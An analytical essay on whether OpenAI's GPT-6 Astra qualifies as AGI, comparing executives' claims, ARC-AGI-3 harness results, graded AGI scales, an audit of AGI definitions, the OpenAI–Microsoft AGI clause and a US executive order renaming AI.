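Google DeepMind had apparently not yet profiled a real model with its new procedure when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Over the next month, executives, benchmark designers, academics and a consultancy gave opinions on whether Astra was AGI. Few used the same definition, and the two men who made the boldest claims did not define AGI.

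### The claims by Brockman and Huang

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch briefing, "Welcome to the AGI era." Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that he thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, Brockman became more cautious when pressed. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he thought it did.

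In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman had been less sure which model would qualify as AGI. He said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, though he also said it was "sort of" here.

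Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. Fortune (2026) reported that he said Astra was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting a post that said 300,000. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make his claim false.

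Huang had announced AGI before. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that the company need not stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). Few researchers accept Fridman's test, but it gave Huang's claim a specific criterion. In August, according to TechSpot, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless.

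The AGI Society observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, and Business Standard compared Astra with the two parts of that definition, breadth and autonomy. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows, Astra scored 41.4%. These figures show progress towards autonomy, but they compare Astra with another model, whereas the charter's definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

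### The two ARC-AGI-3 results

The most widely quoted evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, which Brockman declared "saturated" on launch day. Its puzzles are small turn-based games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, so it measures both whether a player finishes and how many actions the player takes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). For example, if Astra works out that touching a blue tile rotates a bar but doesn't write this down, the reasoning is still available on the next move with the adapter, while with the Standard harness Astra may have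 to discover the rule again.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points more on the adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

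The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed the difference to the software, but the model clearly mattered too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect on Sol of the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction. If the tripling started from 7.8%, it took Sol to about 23%, still far below anything Astra scored on the adapter.

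Either result is reasonable to use. People remember what they just tried, and the adapter lets Astra do something similar, so the adapter result is arguably the fairer comparison with human players. The Standard harness tests every company's model the same way, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra did not do.

The choice of harness can decide a grade. If a scale awarded a level for scoring 85%, the pass mark on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, Astra would miss that level with one harness and reach it with the other. Rankings can also change. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the Standard harness, about half Astra's score, but Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the Strands harness. If this vendor's claim about its own product is right, Astra's lead disappears when each model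 has favourable software. A grade based on such a score describes a model and a harness together, and it means little unless both are named. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the two kinds of result separately.

The Next Web, citing Fortune's comparison of archived copies of the launch post, reports that OpenAI also changed five published figures and that a draft for journalists had given 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the adapter result at maximum effort and 99.9% is the result at high effort, which may explain the difference. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. Choosing the best of the six settings on the adapter adds at most 3.2 points, while changing the harness at maximum effort adds 35.9 points.

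### ARC Prize's human baseline and its verdict

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If ten people try a level and six finish, in 20, 22, 25, 27, 30 and 40 actions, the baseline is 26, and the four who gave up don't count. On the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

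This result comes closer than most benchmark results to what the graded scales require, because it compares a system with a described group of people on the same task. But it places Astra above the median successful player in only one kind of game, and the scales cover a wide range of abilities. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", namely fluid intelligence and how efficiently a system adapts.

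ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". According to The Next Web, its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. A low score can still show that a system falls short of AGI.

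### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, the society distinguished among direct evaluations of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence.

The best direct evidence was for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the test itself. For several other abilities, the society cited figures that OpenAI reported, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional tasks in real software.

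For two of the oldest tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society listed only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to originate something that its designers cannot explain through its design. Evidence from an earlier model is hard to apply to a later one. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, GPT-4.5 succeeded with one prompt but not with another. Astra is far more capable than GPT-4.5, but it might not be better at imitating a person.

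Astra had no direct test results for some proposed abilities. Diario TI warns against reading a missing test as a failure, and a language model could not take some of the tests alone. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, so Astra would need a robot body. This would not count against Astra under Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI, which don't require physical skills.

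The society also refused to credit Astra with another model's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe fluids. It said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. Combining the best results of all OpenAI's models doesn't measure any single system.

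According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence did not yet support the claim that Astra was AGI.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The society's comparison also covers a list of ten tasks with an explicit pass mark. Marcus and Brundage drew it up for a bet at the end of 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was optimistic about AI progress, and Marcus was not. The tasks, in brief, are to:

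1. follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers or inventions;
2. read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters;
3. write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
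7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91%.

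Marcus's 2022 list for Musk had five tasks and required three. Four of those five are on the new list, which leaves out the cooking task. The new list requires eight of ten, which is much harder. Only seven of the tasks are below prize level, so a system that did all seven would still have to produce a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay or a Nobel-level discovery. Very few people could do eight. Success would be strong evidence of generality, as the AGI Society says, but failure would not be much evidence that a system falls short of an ordinary person.

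*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task by the end of 2025. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks as far as he knew, according to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, which quotes him. 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two a few days later, but it is an automatically written summary and so a weak source. Both counts are far below eight.

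Some of Astra's results are relevant to the list, because ARC-AGI-3 resembles the fourth task and the work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the tenth. But the ARC games are much simpler than most commercial video games, and the tenth task covers arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, not just one. In early December 2026 the bet still had more than a year to run.

### Forrester's "barely competent" AGI

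One outside organisation, the business research and advisory firm Forrester, placed Astra on a graded scale and called it AGI. Forrester had published its own scale in August 2025, with four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, put Astra at the first stage.

Hopkins and Gualtieri judged Astra by three abilities:

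- *Tool-building.* Stage one asks a system to combine existing tools into more complex ones. In an ARC-AGI-3 run that allowed it to execute code, Astra wrote new software for the games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrols.
- *Self-learning.* Astra improved during a game by using what it had learned. But the learning ended with the run, so the analysts thought it only just qualified.
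- *Collaboration.* Current models can clarify a goal through back-and-forth with a user, though not reliably. They don't adapt to a person's preferences over months as a colleague would.

Forrester's standard for "competent" is much lower than Google DeepMind's. A Competent AGI in DeepMind's Levels framework performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, while Forrester's stage one requires a system to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision.

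The label is also hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition of AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains, since a system that works in one domain under close supervision seems to fail both conditions. Forrester's stage one also includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and the post gives no evidence that Astra can do this. Forrester's analysts have some commercial interest in the label, since the post ends by inviting clients to book a session about what competent AGI means for their plans.

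Still, Hopkins and Gualtieri wrote their criteria a year before the model existed, which makes their verdict easier to check than Huang's. They accused other independent judges of moving the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence. They noted that Marcus had helped write the AGI Score but answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which they thought were closer to superintelligence. This criticism of the list is fair, because eight successes must include prize-level work.

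### Independent capability indices

Astra's results in independent tests were less impressive than OpenAI's launch figures. The research firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, on which Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026). On the firm's separate index for coding agents, Astra scored two points more than Sol. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than Sol in the firm's tests of customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents, but invented facts much less often.

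These findings don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, although Live Science presents them as doing so. The tests were different, and a model can get better at operating a computer while getting worse at customer support. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis soon rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test sets, so later scores aren't directly comparable with Astra's 61.

An index of this kind ranks models against each other, with no human reference group or threshold. A flat score therefore doesn't count against the claim that Astra is AGI, though it makes a sudden general leap look less likely.

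### The Levels of AGI and the AGI Score

It isn't clear whether anyone had fully graded Astra on the Levels of AGI or the AGI Score by early December 2026. Diario TI described the Levels framework as a way to ask better questions about Astra, but did not assign it a level. "A Definition of AGI", which introduced the AGI Score, graded only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Astra's launch results aren't enough to place it on either scale. Its 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is a share of tasks, not a percentile among skilled adults, so it can't be converted into one of the Levels. It is easier to put an upper limit on its AGI Score. If Forrester is right that Astra's learning ends with the run, it would probably still get zero for long-term memory storage when tested without tools. That would limit its total to 90%, below the 100% threshold set by Hendrycks and colleagues. Marcus, who helped write that definition, could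 therefore have used it to answer Huang instead of asking for prize-winning screenplays.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

The main verdicts compare as follows.

| Judge | Was Astra AGI? | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | yes, in his personal view | none stated |
| Jensen Huang | yes | none stated |
| ARC Prize | not claimed | learning any human skill as efficiently as people do |
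| AGI Society | not shown by the evidence so far | many proposed tests |
| Forrester | yes, at the lowest stage | self-learning, collaboration, tool-building |
| Gary Marcus | no | ten tasks |
| Toby Walsh | very doubtful | all human cognitive abilities |

Some of these disagreements would end if everybody had the same complete set of test results for Astra. Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His doubt is factual, and testers could settle it fairly quickly. The number of Marcus's tasks that Astra can do is also a factual question, although the judges would need some discretion about what deserves an Oscar.

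Blaise Agüera y Arcas still counts the first large language models as AGI because of their breadth, as he told Musser. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than people read, while today's models need most of the internet. The two could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The choice between the 62.7% and the 99.9% is also a matter of definition, since both figures are correct and the dispute is over what counts as part of the system.

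Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not think Astra had achieved AGI, because in her view no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Huang's announcement, but it is an equally good reason not to claim confidently that Astra is not AGI.

This case can't show whether people who use graded scales disagree less than people who don't, because only Forrester graded Astra on one. Forrester's grade did not bring its analysts closer to Marcus on whether AGI had arrived, but they and Marcus disagreed less about Astra itself. Forrester described Astra as useful in one domain under close supervision and said it forgets what it learned when the run ends. That description is compatible with Marcus's view that Astra could do few or none of his ten tasks. Huang's three words included no such description for Marcus to agree with.

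## What the scales share and where each puts its threshold

Of the four main scales, only the AGI Score gives a definite answer on whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The table compares the AGI Score with the Levels of AGI, OpenAI's five levels and Google DeepMind's 2026 plan.

| | Levels of AGI | OpenAI's five levels | AGI Score | Google DeepMind's 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | performance and range of tasks | what a system does, from conversing to running an organisation | ten domains of mental ability | ten cognitive abilities |
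| Reference group | adults with the relevant skill (unskilled people at Level 1) | a person with a doctorate at Level 2, otherwise none | a well-educated adult | a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school |
| Rule for combining results | the system must reach the standard on "most" tasks | none reported | add the ten domain scores | none; each ability keeps its own percentile |
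| Who does the grading | nobody in particular; Morris and colleagues placed systems from 2023 | OpenAI | anyone, by hand | testers, with an independent auditor |
| Point that counts as AGI | a majority of tasks, at whichever level the reader has in mind | nowhere stated | 100% | none set, but a profile that lags behind people on any ability falls short |

"Levels of AGI" applies the term AGI to every general level from Emerging upwards, so in 2023 Morris and colleagues could call ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" and still hold that AGI in the usual sense had not arrived.

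The rules for combining results matter most when a system has one bad gap. Suppose a system can do almost everything a capable office worker can but can't read people, so it misses sarcasm, offends clients and gives way in every negotiation. On the AGI Score it would lose the two points for theory of mind and perhaps a few others, so it might score 98% and still not be AGI. Under the Levels of AGI it could be Competent or even Expert AGI, because it fails only a minority of tasks. Under the 2026 plan it would fall below the human median on social cognition, and that alone would keep it from matching the generality of human intelligence. OpenAI's reported levels don't mention social skill, so the gap would matter only if it kept the system from doing the work of an agent or an organisation.

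None of the four scales requires consciousness, and only OpenAI's top level might require physical work, depending on the organisation. All four compare systems with people at some point. None has an institution that can certify a result, and three come from companies that sell the kind of system the scales grade.

### An audit of AGI definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), J. E. Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, examines how well existing definitions of AGI would work as a public standard for certification, without proposing a new one. Under such a standard, independent evaluators would reach the same verdict on a system even when some parties have a financial stake in the result.

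The audit has five scored criteria and a sixth that Aguilera Briones leaves unscored.

1. *Test.* Can the definition become a test that other people could repeat with the same result?
2. *Breadth.* Does it require success across different domains fixed in advance, or on tasks the system was not prepared for? A definition gets a low mark if whoever makes the claim can pick the tasks.
3. *Autonomy.* Does it specify whether the system must act on its own? Yes and no are equally good answers, and only silence loses marks.
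4. *Comparison.* Does it specify the people or standard with which to compare the system?
5. *Stability.* Will the same rule give comparable results over time?
6. *Control.* Who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, can outsiders check or appeal, and who may revise it?

Each of the five marks is high, partial or low. Aguilera Briones doesn't add them up, because a total would hide the disagreements the audit is meant to expose. He or she marks each family of definitions based on one example.

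| Family | Example | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | a composite: matches or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of capability | Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Psychometric | AGI Score | high | high | partial | high | partial |
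| Skill acquisition | François Chollet's definition and his ARC-AGI puzzles | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Refusal to define | *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) | low | – | – | – | – |

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks it was not prepared for. *Unsocial Intelligence*, a critique of AGI research by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, argues that people disagree about AGI because they value different things. It offers no threshold, so four of the five criteria don't apply to it.

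The measurable definition with the lowest marks is one that Aguilera Briones acknowledges assembling from common formulations, and nobody had proposed it. It is a reasonable way to show what popular claims of AGI leave out, but a definition that someone had actually proposed might do better. For example, it could avoid the low marks for breadth and comparison by naming 500 tasks from many fields in advance and comparing a system with the median office worker.

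Aguilera Briones's audit seems too generous in giving the AGI Score a high mark for its test. Aguilera Briones justifies the mark by the long tradition of standardised human testing, but Hendrycks and colleagues offer a list of task descriptions for people to grade by hand, and they expect graders to disagree. Under the audit's own rules, a procedure gets only "partial" if it leaves open a boundary that affects the decision. One such boundary is whether ChatGPT's memory feature counts as memory, which is worth up to six points. In the audit's defence, GPT-5 is far below 100% with or without those points, so graders would agree that it isn't AGI, though they might disagree about a system at 95%.

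The mark for comparison has a similar problem. The definition names a well-educated adult, but most such adults would probably score below its 100% threshold. The Levels of AGI get only "partial" here because Aguilera Briones considers the link between percentiles and levels unsettled, but Morris and colleagues fix it at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. They leave open who counts as skilled, so "partial" is still fair, but the AGI Score should get no more than "partial" either.

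The high mark for Chollet's puzzles is more a feature of the puzzles than of the definition of AGI. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so the puzzles can only rule it out. Three months after the audit, Astra scored very differently with two harnesses, which shows that even this test needs a rule about what counts as part of the system.

The audit doesn't cover OpenAI's five levels or the 2026 plan. By its rules, OpenAI's levels would probably get "low" for comparison, since only Level 2 names a kind of person to compare against, and "low" for stability, since the company can reword the levels. The 2026 plan would probably get "high" for breadth because it fixes ten abilities in advance, but "partial" for its test because many of the tasks don't exist yet.

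One person chose the definitions and marked them, and nobody has yet tested whether independent markers would agree. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and adds that wider uptake of the argument would benefit its author professionally. The marks also depend on what the definitions are for. If the aim were to trigger protective measures early, a vague but cautious threshold might be better than a precise one, since a false alarm could do less harm than a missed danger.

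Aguilera Briones applies the audit to a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The argument can hold under the performance family if the chosen tasks seem broad enough. It fails under the psychometric family, although the AGI Score also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, because that family requires the whole range of abilities, not just many separate wins. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. Under the economic family, the argument can't be settled without evidence that AI has replaced labour across the economy. The argument also failed under Chollet's family, but based on 2025 results, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That part of the case has been weaker since Astra.

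### Whether grading only moves the dispute

A sceptic could say that graded scales have not settled anything. Whoever builds a scale has to choose the tasks, the people to compare with, the weights and the cut-off, and each choice can change whether a system counts as AGI even if its answers stay the same. If there are two defensible options for each of the four choices, there are 16 possible versions of the scale, and a company that wants to announce AGI and a critic who disputes it can each look for a version that supports their position.

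The final number also doesn't show the choices behind it. A reader who sees "57%" can't tell that speed counts as much as reasoning. Aguilera Briones draws on sociologists who study commensuration, the process by which institutions place unlike things on one scale. Sociologists have found that organisations change their behaviour to suit the rankings that measure them. If an AGI Score began to affect a company's value, its developers would have a reason to train for the cells where points are easiest to gain.

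Aguilera Briones calls countries that regulate or buy AI using thresholds set by others "definition-takers". Nineteen Latin American countries, for example, receive about 1.12% of global AI investment but produce about 6.6% of world output. Such a country can't easily write its own standard, but it could train people to examine an imported one and refuse revisions that don't suit it. This is much easier with the AGI Score, whose tasks and points anyone can read, than with OpenAI's levels.

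Defenders of graded scales can reply that the new disputes are narrower. In the example with 16 versions, testers could publish all 16 verdicts. A system that passes every version is AGI under every defensible choice, and one that passes none is not. If a system fails only the four versions that compare it with professionals and set a 90% cut-off, the remaining dispute is whether AGI should match professionals on nearly everything.

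Testing can also settle many of the new disputes. Testers can measure how well the median lawyer drafts a contract, but no measurement could have settled whether Huang was right about Astra, because he didn't define AGI. Even readers who reject the AGI Score's weights can use its finding that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. Developers can see from that finding what to work on, which they couldn't from a verdict of "not AGI" alone.

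Disputes over the cut-off also become easier to identify. Someone can accept all of GPT-5's marks and still object that the AGI Score is too strict, because a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't fail for poor memory. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument for a different definition, but one that its supporters should make openly while disclosing any interest they have in the result.

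The reply works best for the AGI Score and the 2026 plan, which specify the abilities and reference groups they use. It works less well for the Levels of AGI, since "most" tasks is about as vague as "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. It hardly applies to OpenAI's five levels, because the reported wording doesn't include anything outsiders can test. Testing also can't show how much memory should count compared with vision, because that depends on what people want the system for.

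### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A profile of ten percentiles is awkward to use in a contract, where rights often depend on a single event. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, depended on AGI. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology as soon as OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. The reported threshold was $100 billion in profit, which was fairly easy to check.

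Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to its programming interface on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI. OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. HotHardware adds that Microsoft secured a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that came after AGI.

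Under the announced terms, OpenAI still had to claim AGI first, although HotHardware describes the panel as taking over the decision from OpenAI's board. The panel could protect Microsoft from a premature claim, but if OpenAI made no claim, the panel apparently had nothing to verify, however capable the models were.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners. On 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the news did not change the terms between them (OpenAI, 2026). They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved "remains the same" (quoted in Willison). The contract is private, so outsiders could not test a model against that definition.

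Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. Its licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue to 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone, and Willison took that phrase to mean the same. The Brazilian magazine Exame went further in *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), reporting that the panel no longer existed.

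The announcement supports most of this. It gives fixed dates for the licence and the payments, and its list of terms doesn't mention AGI. But it doesn't mention the panel either, and Aguilera Briones points out that the companies have not disclosed whether the panel still has a function.

The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the immediate cause of the new terms was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. The companies have not said they changed the terms because AGI was impossible to define. Still, the new terms are easier to apply, because they use a fixed date, 2030, which doesn't require a panel to confirm.

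A graded scale could have lowered the stakes of disputes under the old clause. Suppose OpenAI paid Microsoft $1 billion a year until a system scored 90% on an agreed test, and two graders scored the same system at 88% and 92%. The whole $1 billion would depend on which grader was right. If the payment instead fell by $10 million for each point from 0% to 100%, the same disagreement would change it by $40 million. The companies would still have to agree on the test, but they would have less reason to dispute any one score.

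Astra came out after the change. Brockman's September remark welcoming reporters to the "AGI era" had no effect on Microsoft's licence or payments, as far as the published terms show.

### The US order on "Super Intelligence"

Laws also need a yes or no, because a statute either applies to a product or doesn't. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text. The order's first section justifies the change on the ground that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists coined the older term.

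The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever an existing statute, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, calls artificial intelligence. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. An email spam filter would probably qualify. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, the order's definition does not require a system to exceed human ability.

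The order did ask for a new definition. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation for a federal definition that reflects the abilities described in its first section. Those include amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity, and the order gives no way to measure either. The draft also had to include an assessment of whether the new definition should change or replace the statutory definition of AI.

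The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised companies that the order changes very little for now, because it places no obligations on private parties and only Congress can change the statutory definition. If Congress did change it, laws that rely on it could start to cover different products. For example, if the new definition were "systems that outperform human experts in most fields", laws that now cover software that reads X-rays might no longer apply to it. Keeping the current definition under the new name would not change what the laws cover, but it would make "superintelligence" almost useless as a description.

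The order doesn't require anyone to publish the draft, and no version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it isn't clear whether the president received one. He kept promoting the term and, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make it mandatory. A binding rule would probably require a cost-benefit analysis and could face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment.

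OpenAI's leaders have proposed using thresholds more gradually. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Labs would need a yes or no at every step, so they would need a scale with steps above human level. The four scales are little help there. The Levels of AGI have one level for everything better than all humans, the AGI Score stops at 100%, a percentile can't rise once a system beats everyone in the sample, and OpenAI's own levels end with the work of an organisation. A measure with no upper limit, like the Elo ratings for chess programs, would suit the proposal better, but there is no accepted one for general ability.

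### Proposals to drop the threshold or the term

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the search for a threshold is a mistake, because no level of capability will bring sudden economic or social effects. Organisations take years to rebuild their work around a new technology, so the effects depend on adoption as well as ability. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose power was obvious as soon as they existed. In their view, an announcement of AGI would not help businesses plan or governments decide what to regulate.

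The events of autumn 2026 mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI's president announced the AGI era, and no published contract or law changed as a result. One objection is that some abilities call for action as soon as a system has them, such as the ability to help design a dangerous pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because acting on such an ability doesn't require deciding whether the system is generally intelligent. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety policies that can restrict a model's release when it reaches particular capability thresholds, and Hendrycks and colleagues define Pandemic AI separately from AGI.

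Even when a threshold is narrow, someone must decide whether a model has met it. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, OpenAI's policy leaves the final decision to its own leadership. Anthropic also judges its own models, but it publishes a log of changes to its policy and aims for independent outside review. The expert panel in the Microsoft agreement was more independent than either arrangement, at least on paper.

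In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the term. They argue that a shared word creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and that the promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. They want researchers to pursue a larger number of specific goals and to involve a wider range of people in choosing them. Their criticism applies most strongly to a single grade or total. A school that needs a reading tutor gains little from learning that a model is Competent AGI or scores 57%, but it could use separate results for reading and speech.

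Dropping the term would have drawbacks, because forecasters and investors would still want a word for systems that can do most of what people can do, and a new word would need a definition just as much. The White House has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" by decree, which gave its agencies a grander name for the same systems.

It would be easier to keep the measurements and drop the label. Google DeepMind's 2026 plan comes closest to this, since it sets no threshold and calculates no total. Its testers could carry out every stage the same way if nobody called the goal AGI.
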